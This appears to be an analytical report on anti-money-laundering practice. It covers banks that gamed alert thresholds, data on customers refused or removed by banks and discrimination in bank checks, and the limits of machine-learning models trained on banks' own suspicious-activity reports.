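The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) said that sending any amount to a terrorism-connected wallet is illegal, and that a firm therefore needs a risk analysis to justify an alert threshold above zero. NYDFS criticised Block for lacking this justification. This criticism does not show that Block chose the percentages to save labour, so it is weaker evidence of threshold gaming than the U.S. Bank documents.

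NYDFS (2025) examined Block's money transmission and cryptocurrency businesses separately. The regulator attributed the backlog to poor planning, though it was so large that managers could hardly have missed it. At U.S. Bank, by contrast, officials had concealed the caps. Block paid $40 million (Axios, *Block settles with New York for $40 million over compliance failures*, 2025).

### How typical these firms are

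Prosecutors and regulators chose these cases because the failures were serious, so the cases show how threshold gaming works but not how many banks do it. Banks that test their thresholds and adjust them sensibly do not appear in statements of facts, and neither do banks that successfully hide their caps. Companies that settle also have strong reasons to accept the government's version of events, although the U.S. Bank and TD Bank statements quote enough internal messages that readers need not rely on the prosecutors' interpretation.

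Large monitoring failures have continued. FinCEN credited $750 million of Bank of America's October 2026 penalty towards the OCC's penalty, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*. IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Fine Over Failure to Report* (2026) reports that the failures involved $5 billion in suspicious transactions. American Express was fined $350 million over alleged failures to detect and report $13 billion in potentially illicit activity over roughly a decade, according to Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*. The main findings in both cases are unreported activity and weak programmes, which could result from gamed thresholds or from many other faults.

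Warnings often failed. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Fincen fines UBS $125M for money laundering recidivism* that UBS's American brokerage had largely ignored a 2018 order to improve its controls. TD Bank had paid $37.5 million in 2013 over an earlier failure to report, and ING had received DNB's instruction a decade before its settlement. These firms behaved more like the bank in Takáts's model whose fine is too small to make monitoring worthwhile than like the fearful one.

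The U.S. Bank case complicates the charge that banks tune their systems to satisfy supervisors. Geoffrey Berman, the US attorney in the case, said the bank had imposed alert caps to make its programme appear to work properly, Courthouse News reported. But the OCC had warned officials against caps, and FinCEN had already told the industry that it considered caps based on staffing reckless. The practice was so hard to defend to regulators that officials had to hide it. U.S. Bank's main aim was to save money, and the misleading figures helped it keep doing so for longer.

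TD Bank fits the critics' description better, because its managers decided what to monitor partly by what a regulator might demand. In late 2021 they put new Zelle monitoring rules on hold because the rules did not address "an exposed risk or regulatory need". Even so, weaker supervision would probably have led to less monitoring, since the managers were looking for reasons not to spend money.

### Every system needs a cut-off

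A bank accused of threshold gaming can reply that it has to set its thresholds somewhere, and the law accepts this. The U.S. Department of Justice expects banks to test their thresholds and document why they are appropriate, not to abolish them, and Dutch law lets banks concentrate on riskier transactions. Too many alerts can also do harm. A consultant told TD Bank in 2019 that outdated rules were producing so many alerts that staff could not focus on high-risk customers. Even at U.S. Bank, more than 90 per cent of the extra alerts from the re-examination did not lead to a report.

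The reply is sound, but it does not justify U.S. Bank's thresholds. The best cut-off depends on how many of the alerts just below it would lead to reports. About 9 per cent of all the alerts in the re-examination did so, but in the bank's own tests just below the cut-offs, the rate was between 30 and 80 per cent. (The comparison is rough because the re-examination also covered other failures.) The bank could therefore have lowered its thresholds somewhat and found many more reportable cases before reaching the mostly innocent alerts. It could also afford the staff, since after the investigation it had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts.

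ING had not sampled what its caps left out, so it could not use the same defence or be refuted by the same evidence. TD Bank might well have had good reasons to exclude wage payments from detailed monitoring. When a regulator asked about the gap, the bank replied that it had historically rated ACH payments as low risk, but it later found no record of any analysis behind the decision to exclude them.

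Block's 1 per cent threshold for alerts is easier to defend than its threshold for stopping payments. Money moves through many wallets, so an alert for every faint link to a suspicious one could overwhelm reviewers. NYDFS did not rule out an alert threshold above zero if a risk analysis supported it, and Block might have been able to justify 1 per cent. It is much harder to imagine an analysis that would justify allowing a payment to a wallet with 9 per cent exposure to terrorism.

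## Data on customers refused or removed by banks

A bank with too many alerts can also remove the customers who trigger them. This reduces the number of alerts, the backlog and the number of reports filed late. These measures improve whether or not the customers were laundering money.

Banks have an incentive to refuse or remove customers because keeping a launderer risks a fine, while turning away an honest customer loses the bank only the profit on the account and leaves the customer to bear the rest of the harm. Suppose a bank serves 100 small money transmitters, companies that send migrants' wages abroad. Each brings in $20,000 a year, costs $15,000 to monitor, and has a 1 per cent chance each year of exposing the bank to a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $10,000 a year per transmitter, so the bank loses $5,000 on each and would save $500,000 a year by dropping all of them.

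Suppose that the migrants would be $30,000 a year worse off without each transmitter, and that each case of laundering does $500,000 of harm, which averages $5,000 a year per transmitter. The fine only moves money from the bank to the state, so each account is worth $30,000 a year to society (20,000 − 15,000 + 30,000 − 5,000). Closing the accounts saves the bank $500,000 a year but costs society $3 million. It would benefit society only if each case did more than $3.5 million of harm and the launderers did not move elsewhere.

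If each account brought in only $12,000, the bank would lose money on it even without the threat of a fine. It could then truthfully blame either low profits or regulation, because the rules require much of the monitoring that makes the account unprofitable. The US Treasury's de-risking strategy of April 2023 named profitability as the main reason banks drop customers, but also noted that compliance costs affect profitability, so its finding doesn't rule out regulation as a cause. Separating the two causes would require knowing whether the bank would keep the customer if monitoring cost less.

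### Money transmitters, charities and foreign banks

The Treasury strategy identified money transmitters, charities working abroad and foreign banks with few transactions as the customers most affected. All three bring in modest fees and need a lot of checking.

In a 2015 World Bank survey for the G20, 28 per cent of money transmitters and 45 per cent of their agents said they could no longer get banking services. The true shares may be lower, since companies that had lost accounts had the most reason to respond. RegReport's *GAO recaps 'de-risking' findings in hearing, again suggests review of BSA/AML rules* (2018) describes similar complaints from transmitters serving Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia.

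*Onderzoek bankrelaties 2026* (Driel, 2026) reports a survey of 498 Dutch non-profit organisations. Over the previous three years, 68 per cent had had no problems with their bank, while almost a third had, mainly those working internationally. Such problems are much more common than losing an account, so the share that had problems is an upper limit on exclusion among the organisations that replied.

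Large international banks also have foreign banks as customers. A bank in a small country usually cannot clear dollar payments itself, so it holds an account with one of these large banks, called its correspondent. The correspondent processes payments for people it has never met and must rely largely on the local bank's checks. According to the Bank for International Settlements, the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. Its researchers found that banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit finance. Either crime control or avoidance of whole countries would produce that pattern, and the totals do not show how carefully the correspondents assessed each local bank.

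Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, studied how the loss of correspondent banking links affected firms in emerging Europe. They combined confidential data on the severed links, which they attribute to stricter enforcement of financial crime rules, with individual firms' export records. After a local bank lost its correspondents, some of its corporate borrowers stopped exporting and others exported less. Small and medium-sized firms suffered most. Firms made up only part of the loss through domestic sales, so their total revenue and employment fell, and some closed, as Borchert and colleagues report in a later version. Exports of particular products also fell in countries that lost more links, which suggests that competitors did not simply take over the lost trade.

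This is the strongest evidence that exclusion harms people who have done nothing wrong, because the exporters had no say in how well their bank controlled money laundering. The correspondents may still have been right to leave. Some of the local banks may have had serious laundering problems, and the study does not compare the lost exports with any crime prevented.

### Businesses on the US–Mexico border

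For its 2018 study of the south-western border, GAO surveyed 406 banks, including the 115 that operated in the border region, about why they closed or refused accounts. The weighted response rate was 46.5 per cent.

An estimated 80 per cent of the border banks had closed at least one account because of money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. More than 70 per cent had closed the account of a small business that handled a lot of cash, such as a restaurant. But at the very large banks that supplied figures, which made most of the reported closures, closures because of money-laundering risk affected less than half a per cent of accounts in 2016. GAO does not count a closure as de-risking if the bank had credible evidence of suspicious or illegal activity, so many of these closures may have been justified.

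| Reason given by border banks | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| **For closing an account** | |
| The bank had filed suspicious activity reports on it | 93% |
| The customer did not answer questions adequately | 80% |
| The type of customer could harm the bank's reputation | 68% |
| **For limiting or refusing accounts to a type of business** | |
| The business was outside the bank's risk tolerance | 88% |
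| The business attracted more attention from supervisors | 80% |
| The bank could not manage the risk, for example for lack of staff | 69% |

The 80 per cent who cited attention from supervisors are the clearest sign of de-risking, because this reason does not depend on what a particular customer did. One bank told GAO that it had stopped serving money services businesses partly to please its regulator, and that these businesses brought high risk for very little reward. Another stayed out of a border town where it could have done a lot of business, because it feared a penalty big enough to close the bank. Other banks had more ordinary reasons. One dropped wholesalers of used clothing because so many of their customers crossed the border to pay in cash that the bank could not establish where the money came from.

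Three of the 19 border banks that GAO interviewed generally closed an account automatically after one to four suspicious activity reports, depending on the bank. Two others started a review after a set number of reports. If some of those reports are defensive, a customer can lose an account even though nobody at the bank suspects a crime.

Suppose the restaurant owner has a 5 per cent chance each quarter of becoming the subject of a defensive report, regardless of any earlier reports. Over five years, a bank that closes accounts after one report would have a 64 per cent chance of removing the owner. With a limit of two reports the chance is 26 per cent, and with four it is under 2 per cent. If the bank also counts the follow-up reports it files while the same activity continues, a single doubtful judgement could be enough to reach the limit within a year or so.

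The border region also lost bank branches, but the connection with money-laundering rules is less certain. Counties that lost branches between 2013 and 2016 had about 600 suspicious activity reports per billion dollars of deposits, compared with about 60 in counties that lost none. In GAO's national model, a county with 200 reports per billion dollars was about eight percentage points more likely to lose a branch the following year than a county with none. A high number of reports may reflect the cost of compliance or the amount of crime, and GAO could not separate the two effects. Six of the ten banks it asked said compliance problems were not a factor in their decisions to close branches.

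### Discrimination in Dutch bank checks

The Netherlands Court of Audit (2026) compared groups of customers that should have different levels of risk. Its full report, *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* ("large consequences, unknown results"; Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026), covers hospitality businesses, religious institutions, and former politicians and judges.

Hospitality businesses handle a lot of cash and carry a higher risk of money laundering, yet 70 per cent of the 149 owners the auditors interviewed said their bank had never checked them. Most of the others had only had to answer questions. More than 90 per cent of the 75 former politicians and judges reported checks. The law requires extra scrutiny of this group and their relatives, so that figure is weak evidence of how banks choose whom to check.

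The differences between religious institutions are harder to explain. Mosques still faced frequent questions, even about domestic non-cash payments, while Catholic and Protestant churches said their serious problems were mostly in the past. Churches founded by migrants had trouble opening accounts. The auditors based this comparison on conversations with umbrella organisations because too few individual institutions answered a questionnaire.

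A review of 217 reports of suspected laundering that eight banks filed in 2023 found that 61.8 per cent concerned a person with a foreign-sounding surname. A little over a quarter of Dutch residents were born abroad or have a parent who was. If names matched origins exactly, people with a migration background would be about four times as likely as others to be reported. But names are only a rough guide to origin, and prejudice is not the only possible explanation. Banks must apply sanctions and official lists of high-risk countries, and migrant workers may more often be victims of exploitation that leaves suspicious traces in their accounts.

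The auditors called the name disparity and the treatment of mosques indications of discrimination, not proof, because they had not examined the banks' criteria. They added that unequal treatment might be justified if it were based on risk and demonstrably worked, but that nobody had shown that it worked.

Surveys of the public measure perceived discrimination by banks, which is broader than refusal or removal. KPMG's *Onderzoek naar ervaren discriminatie van burgers bij de dienstverlening door banken* (2024) found that nearly one in ten people who had dealt with a bank or payment firm in the previous two years felt or suspected that it had discriminated against them. Hollander and van Werkhooven (2025), in *Ervaren discriminatie bij dienstverlening door banken en betaalinstellingen*, repeated the survey with 4,643 people, about 2,500 of whom had had such contact. The share who definitely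 felt discriminated against fell from 6.5 to 4.9 per cent overall, and from 14 to 9 per cent among people with a non-European migration background. By 2026 the overall share was 4.1 per cent, according to Drimble's *Klanten ervaren minder discriminatie bij banken* (2026).

The fall is encouraging, but these figures cover mortgages and loans as well as money laundering checks. People also cited their age and finances more often than their background. The percentages would also leave out anyone who had given up on banks more than two years earlier.

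Banks and their critics disagree partly about what discrimination means. In NL Times' *Ethnically diverse clients face more checks at Dutch banks*, a representative of the banks says that banks do not choose the high-risk countries and that their checks ignore ethnicity and religion. Rabin Baldewsingh, the government's coordinator against discrimination, replies that a check can discriminate without anyone intending it, though he partly blames the law. Both can be right, because a rule about payments to certain countries will mainly affect people with family there. ING nevertheless apologised in May 2025 for how it had questioned customers (DutchNews, *ING apologises for discriminatory impact of anti-fraud checks*, 2025).

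The Dutch audit also supports the broader criticism that banks respond to supervisors more than to risk. Banks' reports of unusual transactions rose from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024. At one large bank, the auditors found that report quality dropped considerably during a surge in filing, mainly because staff used standard text without explaining the case. They saw signs that such surges came from deadlines agreed with DNB. DNB itself said its supervision had helped make banks so risk-averse that they did more than necessary even where there was no risk of laundering.

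### Political beliefs and "debanking"

The closure of politicians' accounts in 2023 led Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), to collect data from 34 banks and payment firms. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* gives the results as ranges. According to The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority's debanking report*, firms in the middle range closed up to 3.4 per cent of personal accounts and 6.9 per cent of business accounts over a year. Firms also declined up to 35.7 per cent of applications for basic accounts, which are for people who cannot get an ordinary one.

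These rates are far above the half a per cent at very large American banks, but they include accounts that nobody was using. In 2024, the FCA again found that inactivity and concerns about financial crime were by far the most common reasons. The follow-up also showed that apparent rejection rates varied partly because firms handled applications for basic accounts in different ways, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Reports on Payment Account Access and Closures* (2024).

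The FCA found no evidence that firms had closed accounts over lawful political views. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2024) notes that gaps in the firms' records limit this finding. Firms also used "reputational risk" inconsistently as a reason, and could record a political motive under that heading.

The American dispute has been more heated. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal supervisors to stop using reputational risk in ways that could lead banks to drop customers for their beliefs or lawful business. Supporters of the order say that both banks and regulators abused their power. They cite letters in which the FDIC asked banks to pause cryptocurrency activities, and a preliminary OCC review of the nine largest national banks, published in December 2025. The OCC said that between 2020 and 2023 these banks had restricted lawful industries such as oil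 and gas, firearms and tobacco, or required extra approval to serve them. In January 2026 Trump sued JPMorgan Chase for $5 billion, alleging that it had closed his accounts for political reasons.

JPMorgan denied this and said it closes accounts that create legal or regulatory risk. Sceptics argue that political closures are rare and that most people who lose accounts lose them through ordinary compliance decisions. Reuters searched more than 8,000 complaints about closed accounts to the federal consumer bureau and found only 35 that used words such as "politics", "religion" or "conservative". However, customers can complain of a political motive only if they suspect one. Banks often give no reason for closing an account, and they are not allowed to reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report.

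The two sides may be describing different customers. The OCC's findings are reasonable evidence that large banks had policies against some lawful industries, but a policy against lending to coal companies does not explain why a bank drops a money transmitter. Banks and their critics agree that pressure from supervisors was part of the problem. Removing reputational risk from supervision could help some customers, given how many border banks cited it. It would not change the bank's loss on the 100 transmitters, which comes from monitoring costs and the fine for missed laundering.

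Banks must freeze the assets of anyone on a sanctions list, however profitable the account, but they can choose how to treat other customers who share that person's nationality. KPMG found that Russian citizens in the Netherlands reported discrimination relatively often. One man said his Russian wife had had to prove that a supermarket payment was for groceries, which goes well beyond checking a name against a sanctions list.

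### Where excluded customers go

Closing an account can hinder crime because a launderer who loses it has to spend time and money finding another way to move funds. When police on the south-western border first identified funnel accounts as a laundering method, banks closed them. Officials told GAO that banks had also closed other accounts because of information the officials had given them.

But many excluded customers still move money through channels that are harder for the authorities to follow. GAO warned in 2018 that channels outside banks are generally less transparent and so more exposed to laundering and terrorist financing. KPMG found that some Dutch groups had turned to cash or to banks abroad. A government memo in the Dutch audit describes a mosque that kept donations in the building because it could not deposit them. The cash could have been stolen, and if the mosque later tried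 to deposit it, it would look more suspicious than the original collection.

Customers removed by one bank can also move to another. *How the withdrawal of global correspondent banks hurts Emerging Europe* (Borchert and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 93 local banks, which had only partly replaced their lost correspondents, with new partners from Russia and Austria. American investigators would find payments through a Russian bank harder to trace than payments through New York. Launderers can also look for the least strict bank in their own country, as Da Ying Sze did before choosing TD Bank. If strict banks remove suspicious customers and lax banks accept them, the strict banks' figures improve while the total amount of laundering may barely change.

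These examples show that displacement happens, but they don't show how much of the crime continues as a result. The Dutch auditors note that total laundering may not fall even if banks become good at preventing it, because launderers will use other methods. No study in the countries discussed here has measured the net effect. A financial intelligence unit could start by checking how often people whom one bank reported and then removed as customers later appear in other banks' reports. This would give only a minimum estimate of displacement, because it would miss anyone who had switched to cash.

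Closing an account also deprives investigators of new records of who pays whom, which is why police sometimes ask a bank to keep one open. A bank that automatically closes accounts after a fixed number of reports may cut off this information just as investigators start to examine it.

### How far automated risk scores drive closures

According to DNB, Dutch banks have to give every customer a risk profile, and they ask customers questions to build it. Software can therefore contribute to an exclusion long before anyone considers closing the account. A high score leads to more alerts and more questions. If the customer answers badly or late, or staff file a few reports, the bank has a recorded reason to end the relationship.

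The inputs can make this more likely for some groups. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a new account held by a non-domestic customer, a combination banks commonly associate with higher risk. Recent immigrants will often fit that description however they use the account, which is one reason to test such models for fairness.

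It is much less clear how many closures model scores cause. The most direct evidence comes from the three border banks with automatic limits, but they counted reports that staff had decided to file, not model scores, and their rules date from before 2018. The British figures give reasons for closure but do not show whether a person or a program made the decision, and the Dutch auditors did not examine the banks themselves. Automation may matter more from now on, because large Dutch banks expect to cut about 2,600 anti-laundering jobs within two years as AI takes over routine work, according to DutchNews (2026).

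Banks could largely determine why they closed accounts by using their own records. For each closure, they would need the customer's risk score at the time, the alerts and reports that followed, the questions the customer failed to answer, and the name of the person who approved it. Supervisors would also need to know how much the account earned and cost the bank, to distinguish closures driven by fear of a fine from closures of unprofitable accounts. Refused applications are harder to study because rejected applicants leave no transactions to examine, and people who expect a refusal may never apply.

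## Experiments with models trained on past reports

The labels in the training data determine whether an automated risk score picks out launderers or only the kind of customer a bank is used to reporting. Court verdicts would be the best labels, but very few exist. *Tide* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial bank data, cites an estimate that American anti-money-laundering work costs $4.8 billion to $8 billion a year and yields fewer than 700 convictions. A single bank would have only a handful of these convictions among its customers.

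*AMLgentex* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), a project involving the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, notes that news of a conviction rarely reaches the bank promptly, if at all, and that by then launderers may have changed their methods. Models are therefore usually trained with the bank's own reports as labels, as *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) confirms.

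There is a reasonable argument for training models on past reports. Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, point out that banks are legally required to report suspicion, and that whether a court case follows is in principle not their concern. A model that predicts reports would then fit the legal requirement. But the argument holds only if the reports express real suspicion. Östman and colleagues acknowledge that investigators who see many false alarms may flag a transaction "simply out of caution", and such a report gets the same label as any other.

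### When wrong labels do harm

Wrong labels do not always ruin a model. Let p be the probability that a customer with certain characteristics is a launderer. Suppose staff report a share r of launderers and a share d of innocent customers. The chance that the bank has reported this customer is then:

rp + d(1 − p) = d + (r − d)p

If r and d are the same for every kind of customer and r is larger than d, this chance rises with p. A model with enough data would then rank customers correctly by risk, even if most of the reports were mistaken.

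Past reports are a misleading guide to risk when staff report some kinds of customer more readily than others. Suppose 1 per cent of restaurants that take mostly cash are laundering money, and nervous reviewers report 50 per cent of the guilty ones and 20 per cent of the innocent ones. Suppose also that 10 per cent of a certain type of trading company launder money through false invoices. Reviewers seldom recognise this, so they report only 20 per cent of the guilty companies and 1 per cent of the innocent ones. The chance of a report is then 20.3 per cent for a restaurant and 2.9 per cent for a trading company. A model that predicted reports perfectly would rate the restaurants as seven times riskier, although the companies are ten times as likely to be laundering money. A more powerful model would not help, because it would just learn the reviewers' habits more exactly.

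A bank's existing rules can also get into the labels. In *Towards Artificial Intelligence Enabled Financial Crime Detection* (2021), bank experts labelled 10 per cent of the transactions and software labelled the rest. One of the software's rules marked cash transactions above 10,000 as suspicious. A model trained on these labels would tend to miss structuring, just as the rule does. Other rules marked transactions above a certain amount if the money went to listed countries, so the model would also learn the bank's view of those countries. Tests of whether a model treats groups fairly can have the same problem, since the label in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* means only that a transaction is potentially suspicious.

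Launderers who were never investigated are usually recorded in the training data as innocent customers. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a simulation of this problem. Only 14.5 per cent of criminal payments received a confirmed label, and those designed to evade detection were labelled about half as often as standard ones. A real bank would not know either of these figures. With so few evasive payments labelled, a model that was unusually good at catching evasive criminals would get little credit for it.

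Retraining (updating the model with the latest reports) can make such gaps worse. For example, a bank might have 10,000 cash businesses and 10,000 trading companies as customers, and a tenth of each group should be reported. In the first year, staff review 600 cash businesses and 400 trading companies, and file 60 and 40 reports. Unreviewed accounts count as innocent, so the recorded rate is 0.6 per cent for cash businesses and 0.4 per cent for trading companies. If the bank then uses its next 1,000 reviews entirely on the group with the higher score, it files 100 reports on cash businesses and none on trading companies, and the next model learns to rate trading companies as safe.

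The conversion rate stays at 10 per cent throughout, so it does not reveal the problem. A real model uses many characteristics and would probably shift less abruptly. But the data would not correct the mistake unless staff also reviewed some low-scoring accounts.

### Recovering reports or finding criminals

Testing a model against past reports can be very misleading. In an invented example, a bank has reported 1,000 customers, 850 of them innocent people reported defensively and 150 of them criminals. It has failed to report another 150 criminals.

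Model A flags 900 of the reported customers, but only 50 of them are criminals. Model B flags 250 criminals, 150 of whom the bank had reported. To make the models' false alarms comparable, suppose Model B also flags 650 innocent customers whom the bank never reported, so that each model flags 900 people.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 1,000 reported customers found | 90% | 15% |
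| Share of the 300 criminals found | 17% | 83% |
| False positives, if past reports are the test | 0 | 750 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 850 | 650 |

The bank can calculate only the first and third rows, so it would choose Model A. It would count 100 criminals flagged by Model B as false positives because its staff had missed them.

The example is deliberately extreme. Italy's financial intelligence unit gave high ratings to about half of the reports in the study by Gara and colleagues, and the two ways of scoring a model give closer results when the reports are more accurate. But a good score against past reports can't be used to tell whether those reports were accurate.

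### Predicting a Norwegian bank's reports

Jullum and colleagues ran one of the first large tests on real bank data, using transactions from Norway's largest bank between April 2014 and December 2016. They trained a model that combines many small decision trees, then tested it on 4,967 later transactions, 147 of which the bank had reported. When reported transactions were paired with unreported ones, the model scored the reported one higher in about 91 per cent of pairs.

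They also estimated that, with the model, staff could find 95 per cent of the reported transactions while checking 36 per cent fewer transactions than under the bank's existing alert system, or 80 per cent while checking 51 per cent fewer.

These are large savings, but the test could not show whether the model would catch more criminals. All the reported transactions had first raised an alert in the old system, so any launderer that system missed could not appear among the 147. The comparison group included a random sample of ordinary transactions that nobody had investigated.

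The study's main technical lesson was that a bank should also train its model on alerts that staff dismissed. Leaving these out reduced the share of pairs the model ranked correctly from 91 to 85 per cent. Dismissed alerts are useful because they resemble the reported cases more than ordinary payments do, but they also include the reviewers' mistakes. A model trained on ING's dismissals, for example, would have learned to classify the supposed underwear company's account as legitimate.

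The model's inputs included the share of each customer's earlier transactions that had led to alerts or reports. This is a sensible predictor of whether the bank will report someone again, but it also means that a single defensive report could raise the score of the restaurant owner's next deposit and make a second report more likely.

### Predicting which insurance claims to stop

Goldar and colleagues, who include one of the researchers from the bank study, argue that predicting reports may make compliance more efficient without reducing crime. They therefore tried a different target, cases in which a firm had both filed a report and stopped the money.

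Goldar and colleagues used data from Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer. A criminal might insure a stolen car, report it damaged and receive an apparently legitimate payout. The insurer cannot refuse the claim solely because it suspects laundering, since that could alert the customer, but it can refuse if it also suspects fraud. The researchers labelled a claim as laundering only if Fremtind had refused it and reported the customer because of that claim. They left out customers whom Fremtind had reported for other reasons.

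This left 148 laundering cases from 2020 to 2025, compared with about 2.5 million claims that nobody had investigated. Fremtind had also concluded that 1,582 claims were fraudulent and suspected fraud in another 1,800, but had too little evidence in those 1,800 to go to the police. The models used 66 pieces of information available as soon as a customer filed a claim, such as the customer's insurance products and earlier claims. The researchers always trained the models on earlier claims and tested them on later ones.

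Staff can review only a small share of claims, so the researchers measured how many laundering cases appeared near the top of each model's ranking:

Capture rate = 0.25 × R(2%) + 0.50 × R(4%) + 0.25 × R(6%)

R(2%) is the share of all laundering cases that appear in the top 2 per cent of claims, and the other terms are defined the same way. A model that found 50, 65 and 80 per cent of the cases at the three cut-offs would score 65 per cent. Claims in random order would score 4 per cent.

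| What the model learned to predict | Capture rate | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Laundering cases only | 53% | 1.4% |
| Any investigated claim (laundering, fraud or suspected fraud) | 65% | 2.3% |
| Each outcome as a separate category | 58% | 2.2% |

Average precision falls when other claims rank above laundering cases. It is low here mainly because laundering cases are so rare. The last test period contained 29 among about 172,000 claims. At the capture rates in the table, staff who reviewed the top 4 per cent would check nearly 6,900 claims to find about 19 laundering cases, or about one in every 360. They would presumably find some fraud as well. These reviews would have to be brief, because Fremtind currently investigates only about one claim in a thousand.

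The broader label probably helped because it gave the model thousands of suspicious claims to learn from instead of a few dozen. Its advantage was 26 percentage points in the second of the four test periods but only one point in the last, when the laundering-only model had 119 cases to learn from. The broader label may therefore help less as an insurer collects more laundering cases, although each period had 29 laundering cases, so a single case changes the share found by more than three points.

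A refused claim is a more concrete result than a report, because the money does not reach the suspect. The insurer also has a financial reason to look for such cases, which a bank often lacks. But the same incentive could lead an insurer to refuse honest claims, and the study did not independently check whether the refusals were right.

The 65 per cent is also not a share of all laundering. Staff had already caught and refused all 148 claims without the model, and any laundering claim that Fremtind paid without investigation is among the 2.5 million labelled legitimate. The study does show that a model can quickly direct staff to the kind of case they already recognise. This is useful at a firm where, according to Goldar and colleagues, the decision to escalate a claim depends heavily on a few experienced people. The best model also outperformed Fremtind's existing rules, though the insurer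 did not disclose by how much.

None of the 148 cases appears to have led to a prosecution for money laundering. Goldar and colleagues searched Norway's public database of court decisions in February 2026 and found no such case against a Fremtind customer. No court has therefore confirmed any of the labels, but this is weak evidence that the suspicions were wrong, since some of the claims were only months old and prosecutors drop cases for many reasons.

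Three sample investigations show how much the evidence varied. One concerned a sports car worth about $80,000, whose electronic identification matched that of a vehicle reported stolen abroad. In another, a customer claimed about $90,000 for stolen goods after a burglary that looked staged. The investigator suspected undeclared income but did not ask for the bank statements that could have tested this.

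The third customer claimed for a $2,000 television that turned out to belong to a company he was associated with. The retailer confirmed that the purchase was genuine, but the customer could not document how he had come to own the television, so Fremtind reported him. This report looks almost defensive, but the model learned from it as an example of laundering, just as it did from the report about the stolen car.

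### How well experts recognise laundering

The people who create these labels may not be good at telling guilty customers from innocent ones. *The anti-money laundering risk assessment* (Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) tested 80 bank specialists, with nearly seven years' experience on average, and 75 business students with none. Each participant read summaries of 12 real cases and decided whether each showed suspicious activity that might lead to a laundering conviction. Courts had convicted in six of them.

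The specialists were right 50.1 per cent of the time and the students 51.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tossing a coin would give 50 per cent. On average, the specialists flagged as suspicious 66 per cent of the cases that ended in a conviction and 66 per cent of those that did not. They were about 69 per cent confident in their answers.

The test was harder than ordinary alert work. All 12 cases had reached a court, so somebody had already found each of them suspicious, and a bank may have been right to report a customer who was later acquitted. The specialists also had only a short summary, without the full account history. The result suggests that reviewers struggle with doubtful cases, where accurate labels matter most for training a model, but they may still be able to tell a launderer from someone receiving a salary.

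Bank specialists, unlike weather forecasters, seldom find out whether they were right, and Ogbeide and colleagues think this is part of the reason. They also suggest that specialists may report more because they fear enforcement, which would explain why both groups preferred false alarms to missed criminals. But the students had no such fear and were just as inclined to call a case suspicious.

In *Rethinking Experts' Perceptions in Money Laundering Risk Assessment*, Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,497 specialists, interviewed nine, and found that specialists often rely heavily on their organisation's own risk framework. Colleagues who follow the same framework will tend to make the same mistakes. A model trained on thousands of their decisions could average out many independent mistakes, but it will learn the shared ones as if they were signs of crime.

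Detecting money laundering without labels is also difficult. *Machine learning methods to detect money laundering in the Bitcoin blockchain* (2020) reports that detection without any labels failed on Bitcoin data because the illicit transactions were hidden among ordinary ones.

### Artificial data

Artificial data let researchers know exactly who is laundering money. They also help researchers work around the secrecy in this field. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022), a review of methods for banks, found that public datasets were scarce and that many studies did not disclose what information their models used.

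Östman and colleagues simulated 100,000 accounts at 12 banks over 16 weeks, with 1,850 accounts involved in laundering. The models became less accurate as the researchers removed labels. They also generally did worse when the simulated launderers had changed their methods since the training period, which is a problem for any bank that waits years for verdicts.

The simulator can also add wrong labels, for example by marking accounts as suspicious because they dealt with a launderer. However, the published experiments varied the number of labels and the laundering methods, not the accuracy of the labels. Researchers could use the same software to test the effect of defensive filing by making simulated reviewers report innocent cash businesses, training a model on those reports, and counting how many launderers it finds.

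The realism of artificial data depends on the assumptions behind them. Östman and colleagues adjusted the simulated laundering until a simple model had a false-positive rate of about 98 per cent, to match the high rates reported for real monitoring systems. If those rates count alerts that banks closed without a report as false positives, as is usual, the artificial data also depend partly on reviewers' decisions.

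Small changes in the data can greatly alter a model's results. In *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation*, Tariq (of ING) and Hassani (2026) tested a model on six artificial datasets from IBM. The model found roughly 70 per cent of laundering transactions in datasets where they made up about 0.1 per cent of the total, but only 26 to 31 per cent where the proportion was about half that. The lowest figure came from the largest of the datasets with less laundering, which *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) describes as especially close to a real transaction network.

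The model beat nearly all its rivals, so this criticism is not specific to the method. But its one test on real data used Ethereum accounts linked to phishing, not money laundering. Tariq and Hassani also propose using the model to correct the alerts from a bank's existing rules. This could remove false alarms, but it could not find launderers the rules had missed.

Researchers may also build into artificial data the patterns that their model is designed to find. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) calls this detection bias. One person created both the simulator and the detector in *KONTOGRAPH*, which acknowledges that the simulated crimes may be easier to separate from normal payments than real crimes are. *TRACK* (2026) adds that artificial labels may lack the errors, reporting delays and demographic disparities of a working system. Tests on artificial data are therefore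 better for finding a method's weaknesses than for proving that it will work in a bank.

### Who decided that an alert was false

Researchers and software companies often present progress as a fall in false positives. Tariq and Hassani repeat the common figure that 95 per cent of automatic alerts are false, citing a blog post by Persona, a company that sells identity checks. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) cites a machine-learning system with false positives below 3 per cent, compared with more than 95 per cent for rule-based systems.

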